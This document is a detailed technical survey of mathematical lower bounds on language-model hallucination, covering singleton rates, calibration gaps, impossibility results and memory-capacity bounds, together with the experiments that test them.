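With 1,000 facts, a million unseen statements and an innovation rate of 20%, the first bound gives a hallucination rate of at least 18% with 99% confidence. The second bound gives only 0.02%, but with 99.9% confidence, a level at which the first bound gives zero. The proof of the second bound has two cases. If no unseen statement makes up more than 1/(K + 1) of the model's innovation rate, then the facts, of which there are at most K, can't make up all of it, and falsehoods make up at least 1/(K + 1). If some unseen statement makes up more than that, that statement is almost certainly false.

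Neither bound depends on the size of the corpus, but Kalai and Vempala need both halves of the regularity assumption for this. If unseen statements are equally likely to be true but may differ in their expected frequencies, the error term in their bound grows in proportion to n. In the example with 1,000 facts, it exceeds 100% with ten or more training documents. Das and Srivastava show that no amount of data removes hallucinations as long as the model innovates.

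They also translate their results back into missing mass, which weakens the bound by a factor of K + 1. For 1,000 facts and a missing mass of 20%, the translated bound is about 0.01% before subtracting miscalibration, so a miscalibration of 0.01 percentage points cancels it. The translation shows that the dependence on corpus size isn't essential, but it gives almost no information about realistic hallucination rates. The first innovation bound is much more useful. Someone with access to the training data can also estimate the innovation rate by generating text and checking how much of it is new, whereas miscalibration depends on the unknown source.

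Giving up calibration therefore reduces hallucination only as far as it makes the model innovate less, and under these assumptions only a model that never innovates is safe from hallucinating. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true may let a model innovate with fewer hallucinations, because it adds information missing from the training data.

### Impossibility without calibration

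*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2025) shows that a learner choosing from a fixed list of models can't always find one with a low hallucination rate if it sees only true statements. This holds even if the list has two models and one of them never hallucinates. The result makes no assumption about calibration either, and it doesn't average over possible worlds.

In their construction, statements are numbers between 0 and 1. One model generates random numbers from the lower half and the other from the upper half. In the first of two possible worlds, the facts are every number in the lower half and a large but finite random selection from the upper half, and each training example is equally likely to come from either group. In the second world, the halves swap roles. In the first world, the lower-half model never hallucinates, while the upper-half model practically always does, because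 a random number has zero chance of being in a finite selection.

Training data from the two worlds look alike as long as no number occurs twice. Wu and colleagues make the finite selection so large compared with the sample that the chance of a repetition is at most 1 in 4. Therefore, for any learning rule and sample size, there is a world in which the rule has more than a one-third chance of picking the model that always hallucinates. A sample without repetitions has a singleton rate of 100%, so Kalai and Vempala's main term is also largest in this case. The two results differ in strength, though, because the impossibility theorem guarantees only that each learning rule has at least one bad world, as does the textbook version of the no-free-lunch theorem. The impossibility theorem also concerns finite samples, whereas in the theory of language generation in the limit, the learner sees examples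 forever.

A learner that can output any distribution can avoid hallucinating by repeating its training data. To exclude this, Wu and colleagues require the model to be as informative as the source, for example by giving statements outside the training data at least as much probability as the source does. They show that a learner can achieve this with few hallucinations if the set of facts belongs to a class that has finite VC dimension and is known in advance. The VC dimension is the largest number of statements for which the class allows every combination of true and false.

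Wu and colleagues' learner keeps every candidate set of facts consistent with the training data. It then chooses the most informative model whose hallucination rate would be below a target ε no matter which candidate is true. The number of examples it needs is roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε, and for some classes no learner can do substantially better. They acknowledge that the method is computationally inefficient.

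This condition shows why arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, remain hard. If we take one claim for each person, such as "born on 3 July", any combination of these claims could be true, so the VC dimension is at least the number of people. It isn't higher, because two different dates for the same person can't both be true. The guarantee therefore needs at least on the order of one example per person, so learning saves little over memorising. Facts that follow a simple rule can have a small VC dimension however many there are.

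Prior knowledge doesn't always help a learner that is restricted to a fixed list of models. Wu and colleagues describe two possible sets of 100 facts that share only one fact, and a source that produces only that fact. The learner must choose between a model that generates the first set and one that generates the second. The shared fact doesn't indicate which set is correct, and a wrong choice means a hallucination rate of 99%. Wu and colleagues also show that learning becomes possible if the source is informative enough to separate such cases.

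### Experiments with singletons and miscalibration

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact occurs. They drew the number of repetitions from Pareto distributions, which have heavy tails, so a few facts can occur very often. They raised or lowered the singleton rate by changing the distribution's shape.

The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Such a model can hallucinate by joining parts of different lists, such as the genre "drama" from one and the year of another drama. Each model trained on 10,000 statements and generated 10,000 new ones. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose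 roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

The bound explains the gap only through miscalibration, which must have been around 50% at the upper end if the error terms were small. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, but that the relationship between the three quantities varied considerably with the type of model and the data, so they treat the bound as a qualitative guide. Das and Srivastava repeated a version of the experiment with 10,000 biographical records. Models that used three or more preceding items rarely produced anything new, and in every case the innovation rate and the hallucination rate were identical. They note that this is unsurprising for data with so little structure.

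Miao and Kearns then held the singleton rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated the models. In the bigram models, they did this by counting some training statements twice. Double-counting 312 statements, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. When they counted every statement twice, the effect disappeared because the relative frequencies were the same as in the original data.

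They also fine-tuned four language models on 10,000 synthetic biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. To make the models miscalibrated, they repeated a small part of the training data several times, either early or late in training.

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training |
|---|---|---|
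| T5-Small and T5-Large | little or no change | fewer hallucinations |
| GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large | 8–10% fewer hallucinations | more hallucinations |

The largest effect described in detail was in T5-Small at a singleton rate of 27.65%, where repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced hallucinations by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy at completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same, but it would have continued to improve without the repetition. Repeating examples both early and late in training had little effect in any of the models.

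Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts and so less likely to produce statements from the uncertain tail of its distribution. This fits the T5 results. But GPT-2 hallucinated more after late repetition, which shows that miscalibration alone is not enough to reduce hallucinations, as the bound already implies. Miao and Kearns also warn that repetition may bias a model towards the repeated facts, and they did not test whether it harms the model's ability to learn rules.

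One proposal for real models, whose source distribution is unknown, is to estimate miscalibration by comparing the model's probabilities with frequencies in the training sample. This estimate can be badly misleading. A model that reproduces its training sample exactly would have an estimated miscalibration of zero, so the formula would predict a hallucination rate close to the singleton rate, even though the model never hallucinates. The comparison would need data that wasn't used to train the model.

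### Knowledge that follows from rules

These experiments on invented or recombined records were all designed to make unseen statements almost equally plausible. The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic, where an unseen true sum is far more plausible than an unseen false one. Suppose a corpus contains a million random additions of two four-digit numbers. There are 81 million such pairs, so about 99% of the additions in the corpus are singletons. The Good-Turing estimate is correct, since the next addition will almost certainly be new. But a model that has learned to add can generate new additions without error.

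A high singleton rate thus shows that much is new, but concluding that a model will get the new part wrong also requires regularity. Many subjects are partly predictable, falling between lunches and arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala mention "predictable eaters", who have the same lunch in the same place every day. A model can guess their unseen lunches from the seen ones, and r becomes so large that the bound is useless.

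Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, study such an intermediate case. They observe that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions a model has practically no chance of producing an unseen truth, which would make scientific discovery impossible. They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling whether they are true. Given the data, each has a probability between α and β of being true. For the statements that a model generates from the frontier, the ratio of expected discoveries to expected hallucinations then satisfies

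α/(1 − α) ≤ discoveries/hallucinations ≤ β/(1 − β)

If a model gives 20% of its probability to frontier statements and each has a 50% chance of being true, 10% of its output should be discoveries and 10% hallucinations. If each has a 90% chance, the hallucination rate falls to 2%, even though the singleton rate and calibration may not have changed. The singleton rate also limits discoveries. Ignoring error terms, a calibrated model's expected discovery rate is at most β times the singleton rate, and at least α times the singleton rate multiplied by the share of the model's unseen statements that lie on the frontier.

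Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given regulatory effects. They counted a discovery only if the output exactly matched a result published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries in both fields, but the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. Exact matches would have been extremely rare if all unseen formulas and sequences had been equally plausible, so regularity fails in these fields. The experiments don't show how much this lowers the hallucination bound, because that depends on α and β, which nobody knows for real scientific questions.

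## From judging statements to generating them

The missing-mass bound requires unseen statements to be about equally plausible. Kalai and colleagues removed this requirement in their 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. They start from how well a language model can tell valid statements from false ones, whatever the reason for its mistakes. They prove that if a model does this badly, it must also generate false statements, unless its probabilities depart from those of the training text.

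### Using a generator as a judge

The judging task is a test in which half of the items are valid and half are false. The valid items come from the training distribution, which is assumed to be free of errors. Each false item is a random choice from all plausible false responses to its prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every response, so one can turn it into a classifier that accepts a response if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false responses, and rejects it otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing.

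The main theorem (Theorem 1 in the preprint, Theorem 2 in *Nature*) holds for any model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses. If there are many prompts, |V| is the largest number of valid responses to any one prompt, and |E| is the smallest number of false ones. The error rate is the probability that the model's response is false, and "I don't know" counts as valid. A longer text, such as a biography, counts as false if it contains any falsehood. The calibration gap δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the responses it accepts and the total probability that the training distribution gives to them.

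For birthdays, each person has 364 false dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 0.55%. Suppose the training text always gives a date, and a model has stored the right date for 80% of prompts, weighted by frequency. For the other 20%, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date then gets 0.2740%, just under the threshold of 0.2747%, so the classifier rejects every date for those prompts. These rejections are wrong only for the true birthdays, which make up 20% of the valid items and 10% of the whole test. Both the model and the training distribution assign 80% probability to the accepted responses, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 19.45%, and the actual rate is 19.95%.

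A good judge can still be a bad generator, so the converse doesn't hold. If a model gives every true birthday a probability of 0.5% and spreads the other 99.5% evenly over the false dates, each false date gets 0.2734%. The classifier accepts all the true dates and rejects all the false ones, but the model answers wrongly 99.5% of the time. Its δ is also 99.5%, which means it fits the training text very badly.

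### The proof on each side of the threshold

Above the threshold, the misjudged responses are the falsehoods that the classifier accepts. Half of the test items are false, and when a false response to a given prompt is drawn, any particular one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. An accepted falsehood therefore adds at most 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate for that prompt. The model generates this falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|, since otherwise the classifier would have rejected it. Each accepted falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

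Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid responses it rejects. Let b be the total probability that the training distribution gives to rejected responses. The training distribution contains only valid responses, so all of b belongs to valid responses. Half of the test items are valid, so these mistakes add b/2 to the misclassification rate.

The total probability the model puts below the threshold differs from b by exactly δ, because both distributions add up to 1 and so differ by the same amount on either side of the threshold. The model therefore gives rejected responses a total probability of at least b − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid responses, since each prompt has at most |V| of them and each rejected response gets at most 1/|E|. False responses therefore get at least b − δ − |V|/|E|. Here b is twice the part of the misclassification rate that comes from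 below the threshold, and adding the part from above the threshold gives the theorem.

The proof does not rely on neural networks or word-by-word prediction. It also covers models that search the web, although a search that finds the right answer should lower the misclassification rate.

### Why pretraining makes the calibration gap small

In pretraining, developers minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p̂(x) over texts x from the training distribution, where p̂(x) is the model's probability for the text. Kalai and colleagues consider what happens to this loss if one multiplies the probabilities of all accepted responses by a factor s and then rescales everything to add up to 1. If the model gives the accepted responses a total of a, and the training distribution gives them t, the loss changes by

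ln(1 − a + s·a) − t · ln s

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is a − t, and its absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a slightly larger or smaller s lowers the loss, so the model isn't at a local minimum. A model from any family flexible enough to approximate this rescaling should therefore have a small δ after training.

For example, if a is 70% and t is 80%, a factor of about 1.7 closes the gap, but the loss falls by only 0.04 bits per response. A model can therefore come very close to the lowest possible loss and still have a δ of 10 percentage points, which would halve a floor of 20%. The argument concerns the loss on new text from the training distribution. A model that only repeats its training examples has a very low loss on those examples, but its δ is as large as the missing mass.

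This calibration requirement is weaker than the one in Kalai and Vempala's theorem because it compares the model with the source at a single threshold rather than at every level of probability. The miscalibration δ is never larger than the earlier theorem's measure, and it is easier to estimate. One can sample responses from the model and new text from the training distribution, then compare the share of each that lies above the threshold.

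### The singleton rate with prompts and abstentions

To get a number from the theorem, one needs the misclassification rate. For arbitrary facts, the singleton rate supplies it. In the set-up that Kalai and colleagues use, each prompt has its own list of possible answers, and the right one is a uniformly random choice, independent of the answers to other prompts. The training text responds to each prompt with the right answer some of the time and with "I don't know" the rest of the time. A prompt is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number N of training examples. For any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

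error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The proof relies on the training data containing nothing about the answers to unseen questions, so it can treat those answers as drawn after training. Suppose the classifier accepts 40 of the 365 dates for a stranger. The chance that it rejects the true date is 325/365, and on average it accepts 40/365 of the false ones. These fractions add up to 1 however many dates the classifier accepts, so its misclassification rate on unseen questions averages one half. Doubling this gives an error rate of 100% on those questions before corrections. The total weight of unseen questions is the probability that the next training example answers one, which the singleton rate estimates by the Good-Turing method.

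Independence between prompts makes the bound much stronger for birthdays. Kalai and Vempala's proof used Markov's inequality, which lowered the bound by 82 percentage points at 99% confidence. With independent answers, the proof can use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which reduces that term to 0.55 points. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sum of independent quantities is far from its expected value. The sampling error term, however, grows. The results for a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0 are as follows.

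| Training examples | Sampling correction (percentage points) | Error rate at least | Rate that some calibrated algorithm achieves, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 | no bound | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 4.2 | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% | 20.1% |

Kalai and colleagues give the same constants in the supplement to the *Nature* article. The floor at a million examples is low mostly because they simplify the end of the proof by replacing several square roots with one shorter expression. Without this replacement, the argument subtracts only about 2.7 points for sampling error at a million examples, and the floor is 16.7%. At a hundred million examples, the floor is 19.2% instead of 18.0%.

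The last column of the table comes from an algorithm that memorises every answer in the training data. For an unseen question, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. It has a δ of zero because it gives all dates for an unseen person the same probability. With 99% probability, its error rate is at most

singleton rate − singleton rate/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N

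where |E| is now the largest number of false responses to any prompt. At a hundred million examples, the floor is therefore within about two percentage points of a rate that a calibrated model can reach.

The preprint's introduction summarises the theorem more loosely. It says that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect base models, which have only been pretrained, to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. But the singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. Suppose the training data mention 200 people's birthdays once each and 800 people's ten times each. Then 20% of the facts appear once, but they account for only 200 of the 8,200 mentions, so the singleton rate and the lower bound before corrections are both 2.4%.

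Abstentions in the training text reduce the lower bound on the rate of false answers. Suppose 40% of new training examples would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and half of these examples say "I don't know". Only the other half count toward the missing mass, which is therefore 20%. A calibrated model can then abstain on 20% of all prompts and guess on another 20%. If the training text always gave a date, a calibrated model would have to guess on all 40%.

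All of this assumes no distribution shift. Kalai and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic and say error rates may be even higher when it fails, although a shift towards celebrities would lower them.

### How a model that abstains escapes the bound

A model that answers "I don't know" to every prompt gives no false answers, so the theorem's lower bound can't be above zero for it. Suppose 95% of the training examples give a date and 5% abstain. The classifier accepts "I don't know" and rejects every date, so it misjudges the true dates, which make up 47.5% of the test. The main term of the bound is twice this, or 95%. The model gives the accepted responses a probability of 100%, while the training distribution gives them 5%, so δ, the difference, is also 95%. Subtracting δ cancels the main term and leaves the bound slightly below zero.

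A useful model would abstain only when it lacks the answer. The earlier model has stored 80% of the birthdays, and its training text always gives a date. It could treat the other 20% in three ways, each with a misclassification rate of 10%.

| Response to the unseen 20% | False answers | δ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random date, with all dates equally likely | 19.9% | 0% | 19.5% |
| The same arbitrary date every time for a given person | 19.9% | 19.9% | below 0% |
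| "I don't know" | 0% | 20% | below 0% |

The model in the last row, which abstains, needs a δ of 20% because δ measures calibration against the training text, in which people did give dates. In everyday use, a speaker is calibrated if 90% of the things they are 90% sure of are true. The model is perfectly calibrated by that standard, since it answers only when it is certain and right.

After pretraining, developers usually train a chat model further with human feedback or other rewards. This post-training doesn't minimise cross-entropy loss alone, so the argument for a small δ no longer applies. Kalai and colleagues expect that post-trained models may be poorly calibrated. The fall in GPT-4's calibration after reinforcement learning fits this expectation, but it was measured on a multiple-choice exam, which doesn't give an estimate of δ for birthdays.

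If δ is large, the theorem gives no useful lower bound, and models can behave very differently. The second and third models in the table have almost the same δ, but one gives false answers to a fifth of all prompts and the other gives no false answers. Post-training can push a model in either direction, but the preprint argues that it often pushes towards guessing, because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know".

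### Whether the theorem makes hallucinations inevitable

Some readers have taken the result as proof that nobody can stop language models from hallucinating. Skila AI (2026), a news site, wrote that "OpenAI just proved its own product can't be fixed" and called hallucinations mathematically unavoidable. Its summary of the theorem gave the generative error rate as at least twice the error rate on yes-or-no questions and left out the corrections.

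Without δ, the statement is false. In a December 2025 talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Vempala presented the version without δ and then said that it "can't be true", because a model could always answer "I don't know". He added that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucinations. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues list the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception, because models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and Vempala had already warned against reading their earlier theorem as showing that hallucinations are inevitable.

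The preprint says that hallucinations are inevitable for base models, but this holds only if the base model has a small δ and there are questions on which it can't distinguish valid answers from false ones.

A model that avoids false answers also has to leave some questions unanswered. In the birthday example, the model that gives no false answers leaves 20% of the prompts without a date. Kalai and colleagues say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable whatever the model's size or ability to search. This is consistent with their denial that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can fail to answer a question without giving a false answer. Skila AI's conclusion would be right about a product that had to reproduce the habits of its training text, including how rarely people there admit that they don't know something, but developers don't have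 to build such a product.

### Models that represent a concept badly

A model can also misjudge statements even when the training data are enough to determine which are true, because no setting of its parameters captures the pattern. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model in a family can reach with any threshold. By the main theorem, every model in the family then generates errors at a rate of at least 2 · opt − |V|/|E| − δ.

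For multiple-choice questions with C options, one right answer and no abstention, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound without a calibration term:

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt

The proof uses a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1, so the classifier accepts each response with exactly the probability that the model gives it. The classifier wrongly rejects the right answer as often as the model errs, and it wrongly accepts a random false answer at most 1/(C − 1) times as often. Right answers and random false answers each make up half of the test, so the average misclassification rate is at most the error rate times C/(2(C − 1)). At least one threshold has a rate no higher than this average, so opt is no higher either. With no information about the answer, a classifier is wrong half the time on average, and replacing opt with 1/2 in the bound gives 1 − 1/C, the guessing floor for forced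 answers.

The preprint's example is a trigram model that has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The options are "her mind" and "his mind". The model predicts "her" or "his" from only the previous two words, "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability q in both cases. If the two prompts are equally common, its error rate is (1 − q)/2 + q/2, which is 50% for every q. The theorem gives the same figure, because C is 2 and opt is 1/2. More training data wouldn't help. An n-gram model with a longer context could get both right, but the data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the context.

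DeepSeek-V3 has trouble counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" for a similar reason. It receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, spells the word out and counts reliably. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3 didn't lack information. Such a floor therefore applies only to one family of models, and a better model can go below it. The preprint calculates opt only for the trigram example, so it gives no figure for current language models.

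Some questions are too hard for any efficient model to answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues consider prompts that ask a model to decrypt a message without the secret key. If the cipher is secure, no efficient classifier can do much better than chance at telling true decryptions from false ones. If the classifier's misclassification rate is at least 49.5% and there are a million possible messages, a model with a δ of zero gives a false decryption at least about 99% of the time. The training examples might contain enough information to determine the key, but finding it would take too much computation.

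References to books and articles are harder to classify. Their singleton rate is presumably low, though Kalai and Vempala make an exception for very recent papers, such as those published within the last day. The missing-mass bound therefore gives no reason to expect many invented references.

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation without having them search the web. The correct answer is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. Each chatbot invented a different title. GPT-4o dated the dissertation to 2002, DeepSeek-R1 placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama 4 placed it at MIT in 2007.

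The main theorem can cover such errors, because a high singleton rate is only one possible source of misclassification. If a model misjudged 15% of test items about references, its error rate when generating references would be at least 30% minus the corrections, even if every reference appeared a hundred times in the training data. But that rate would have to be measured, and the preprint doesn't report it. Even then, the theorem would link the misjudgments to the generated errors, both symptoms of the same problem, without explaining either.

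Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible explanation. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles in the world, but the parameters must also encode many other kinds of information. They think this justifies letting a model consult a database of facts when it generates text, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data.

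## Facts seen in training but stored in too little memory

A model with limited capacity can be wrong about facts that were in its training data. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often this happens. They consider N questions with K possible answers each and draw every right answer at random. The model is trained on the answers to M randomly selected questions and stores what it learns in B bits of memory. It must then answer all N questions, each equally often, without looking anything up.

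Let δ*(r) be the lowest possible error rate with r bits per fact. It is the inverse of the rate-distortion function R(D), which gives the bits needed for an error rate D. The bound is

error rate ≥ (M/N) · δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K)

The first term is the error on observed facts, weighted by their share of the questions. It is zero if the memory has at least log₂ K bits per observed fact, which is enough to store every answer exactly. The second term is the minimum error from guessing on questions the model never saw answered.

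### Why a small memory forces errors

Write X for the list of the M observed answers and X̂ for the answers the model later gives to the same questions. A memory of B bits carries at most B bits of information about X. The model computes X̂ from its memory, so the data-processing inequality gives

I(X; X̂) ≤ B

Because the right answers are independent, the information the model has about each of them adds up to no more than I(X; X̂). If the model errs on fact i with probability Dᵢ, Fano's inequality requires at least R(Dᵢ) bits about that fact. Therefore

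R(D₁) + … + R(D_M) ≤ B

The last step uses the convexity of R, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. R is convex because a model could use one code for some facts and another for the rest. Its bits and errors per fact would then be weighted averages of the two codes' values, and the best code does at least as well as this mixture. By convexity, the average of the R(Dᵢ) is at least R(D), where D is the average error rate. So R(D) ≤ B/M, which is the same as D ≥ δ*(B/M).

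Suppose there are 1,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and the model observes 800 of the answers. Storing these exactly takes 3.32 bits each, or about 2,658 bits. If the memory has 1,329 bits, there are 1.66 bits per fact, half of what exact storage needs. Solving R(D) = 1.66 gives an error rate of about 0.26 on the observed facts, and the overall error rate is at least

0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.39

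With unlimited memory, the overall error rate would be 18%, all from unobserved questions. Storing 400 answers exactly in the 1,329 bits and guessing the rest would give an overall error rate of 54%.

A counting argument shows that 26% is achievable for large sets of facts. The argument uses 2^B random lists, each with an answer to every question. Training consists of finding the list that agrees best with the observed facts and storing its number, which takes B bits. The chance that a random list is wrong on at most a share D of the observed facts is about 2^(−M·R(D)), so once B exceeds M·R(D), at least one list will probably be that good. In the example, the best list is right on about 590 of the 800 observed facts, and on about 20 of the other 200 questions by luck. The argument shows that the bound is tight, but it doesn't give a practical way to train a model, because nobody could search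 2^1329 lists.

### Whether the model needs a list of what it has stored

Wang and colleagues assume the model is given the list of observed questions and doesn't have to store it. If it did, it would need log₂(N choose M) bits of its memory to record which M of the N possible questions it had seen. In the example, this is about 717 bits, leaving 612 bits for the answers, or 0.77 per fact. The lower bound for observed facts rises from 26% to 49%, and the overall lower bound from 39% to 57%.

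They count this memory only for models that must encode the list explicitly, and a model that has to answer everything doesn't need to. Computer scientists call this task the retrieval problem. In an example that *What if we tried Less Power?* (2023) repeats, a data structure has to return the right gender for names such as John and Mary, but may return anything for "Banana". *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008) showed how to do this in little more space than the answers take up, without storing the names. Hash functions assign each name a few cells of a table, and the answer is the sum of those cells. The table is filled by solving a system of equations, one for each known name. The hash functions also assign cells to "Banana", and their sum is an arbitrary answer.

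When the model must answer every question, arbitrary answers to unobserved questions don't raise its error rate, because any answer to such a question is equally likely to be wrong. The random lists above also don't require an index of observed questions, since each list covers all 1,000 questions. So 39% remains the correct lower bound for large sets of facts, even if everything the model stores counts toward its memory limit. The 57% figure applies only to a design that keeps an explicit index.

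The memory requirement returns if the model should abstain on questions it hasn't seen answered. *Various improvements to text fingerprinting* (2013) points out that detecting whether an item belongs to a set requires storing the set in some form. The model in the example needs the 717 bits to say "I don't know" to exactly the 200 unobserved questions.

### More facts in the same memory

If developers add facts to the training data but the memory stays the same size, there are fewer bits per fact, and the floor on observed facts rises. The overall floor cannot rise, however. Suppose the model observes m additional facts. It could keep using its whole memory for the first M facts and guess the new ones. By convexity, spreading the memory over all of them is at least as good:

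δ*(B/(M + m)) ≤ [M · δ*(B/M) + m · (1 − 1/K)] / (M + m)

If we multiply both sides by (M + m)/N and add the guessing errors on the remaining questions, the left side becomes the new overall lower bound and the right side becomes the old one.

Wang and colleagues calculated both floors for 5,000 questions, ten possible answers and 160 bits.

| Facts observed | Bits per fact | Floor on observed facts | Overall floor |
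|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

The 160 bits can store 48 answers exactly. A model that does this and guesses the rest has an error rate of 89.1%, however many facts it observes. Spreading the bits over all 5,000 facts, at 0.032 bits per fact, gives a lower error rate. For example, the model can divide the questions into 48 groups of about 104 and store only the most common answer in each group. An answer occurs about ten times per group on average, but the most common one occurs about 15 times, so the model answers about 15% of questions correctly, compared with 10% by guessing.

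Wang and colleagues distinguish this forced sharing of memory from selective storage, in which the model may store only some of the facts. Their formulas give both the same floor, because convexity implies that storing fewer facts never helps. They list forced sharing among the mechanisms that could produce a U-shaped curve, in which adding data eventually raises the overall error rate. With ideal codes, forced sharing alone can raise that rate if users ask mainly about facts that used to have plenty of memory, but not if they ask all questions equally often. For example, if users ask only the first 50 questions, spreading the memory evenly over all 5,000 facts raises the floor on their questions from 1.1% to 83.1%. Interference between facts, which ideal codes avoid, could also raise the overall error rate.

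### Rules and abstention

If each stored fact yields c answers by rule, the bound becomes

error rate ≥ (cM/N) · δ*(B/M) + (1 − cM/N)(1 − 1/K)

where M now counts base facts. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the earlier example come from 500 base facts that answer two questions each. Observing 400 base facts covers the same 800 questions as before, but the 1,329 bits are now enough to store every observed fact exactly. The floor falls from 39% to 18%.

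The theory assumes that the rules take up none of the model's memory and are one-to-one, so a wrong base fact makes every answer derived from it wrong. For example, a wrong birthday gives the wrong number for that day of the year. The rule that turns a birthday into a zodiac sign is not one-to-one, so a birthday that is off by a few days often still gives the right sign.

A model that may abstain can concentrate its memory on the questions it will answer. If it answers A questions and has stored L facts among them, Wang and colleagues give the error rate on the answered questions as

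(L/A) · δ*(B/L) + (1 − L/A)(1 − 1/K)

For the 1,000 unrelated questions and 1,329 bits, this gives the following minimums, again with free knowledge of which questions the model has stored.

| Questions answered | False answers | Share of answers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 600 | 92 | 15% |
| 800 | 210 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 390 | 39% |

To reach the lower rates, the model has to select which facts to abstain on when it stores them. If it spreads its memory over all 800 facts with the best code, each answer has the same 26% chance of being wrong. Abstaining on half the facts then halves the number of false answers, but 26% of the remaining answers are still false.

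### Experiments with injected facts

In their experiments with made-up names and random digits, Wang and colleagues varied the number of facts from 512 to 28,672. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's rank determines how many parameters it has. Each fact appeared in two phrasings, and the researchers trained the models for eight or ten passes over the data. They then asked the models for the digit for each name and counted responses without a valid digit as wrong.

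The table gives the error rates of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on direct questions about facts from its training data. The figures are averages over three runs. The numbers in brackets, calculated from the error rates as M · R(D), are the fewest bits about the facts that a model with this accuracy can have retained.

| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
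|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% (1,500) | 11.8% (5,000) | 70.4% (1,800) | 88.4% (60) |
| 16 | 3.2% (1,500) | 4.7% (5,900) | 38.2% (9,400) | 86.2% (300) |
| 64 | 2.1% (1,600) | 3.0% (6,200) | 10.5% (20,500) | 71.2% (5,700) |

As the theory predicts, errors increase with the number of facts, and at a higher rank, it takes more facts for errors to rise. The pattern was similar in three larger models with rank-16 adapters. With 8,192 facts, the error rate was 29% for Qwen3-32B, 33% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 43% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only part of its parameters for each word.

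The size of the errors fits the theory less well. The number of bits needed to produce the model's answers falls sharply when there are many facts to store, whereas it would level off if the adapter had a fixed memory and used it ideally. At rank 4, the model retained at least 5,000 bits when it trained on 2,048 facts. With 5,000 bits, the best code for 28,672 facts has an error rate of about 73%, but the model's was 88%. By contrast, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that the total amount a model memorises stays constant as the dataset grows beyond its capacity, as expected with a fixed memory.

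Even the rank-4 adapter has about three million trainable parameters, and storing all 28,672 digits exactly takes only about 95,000 bits, so much of the error at high loads probably comes from interference between facts or from too little training. Ten passes over the data may be too few. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), models needed at least 20 passes to come close to the lowest hallucination rate for their size.

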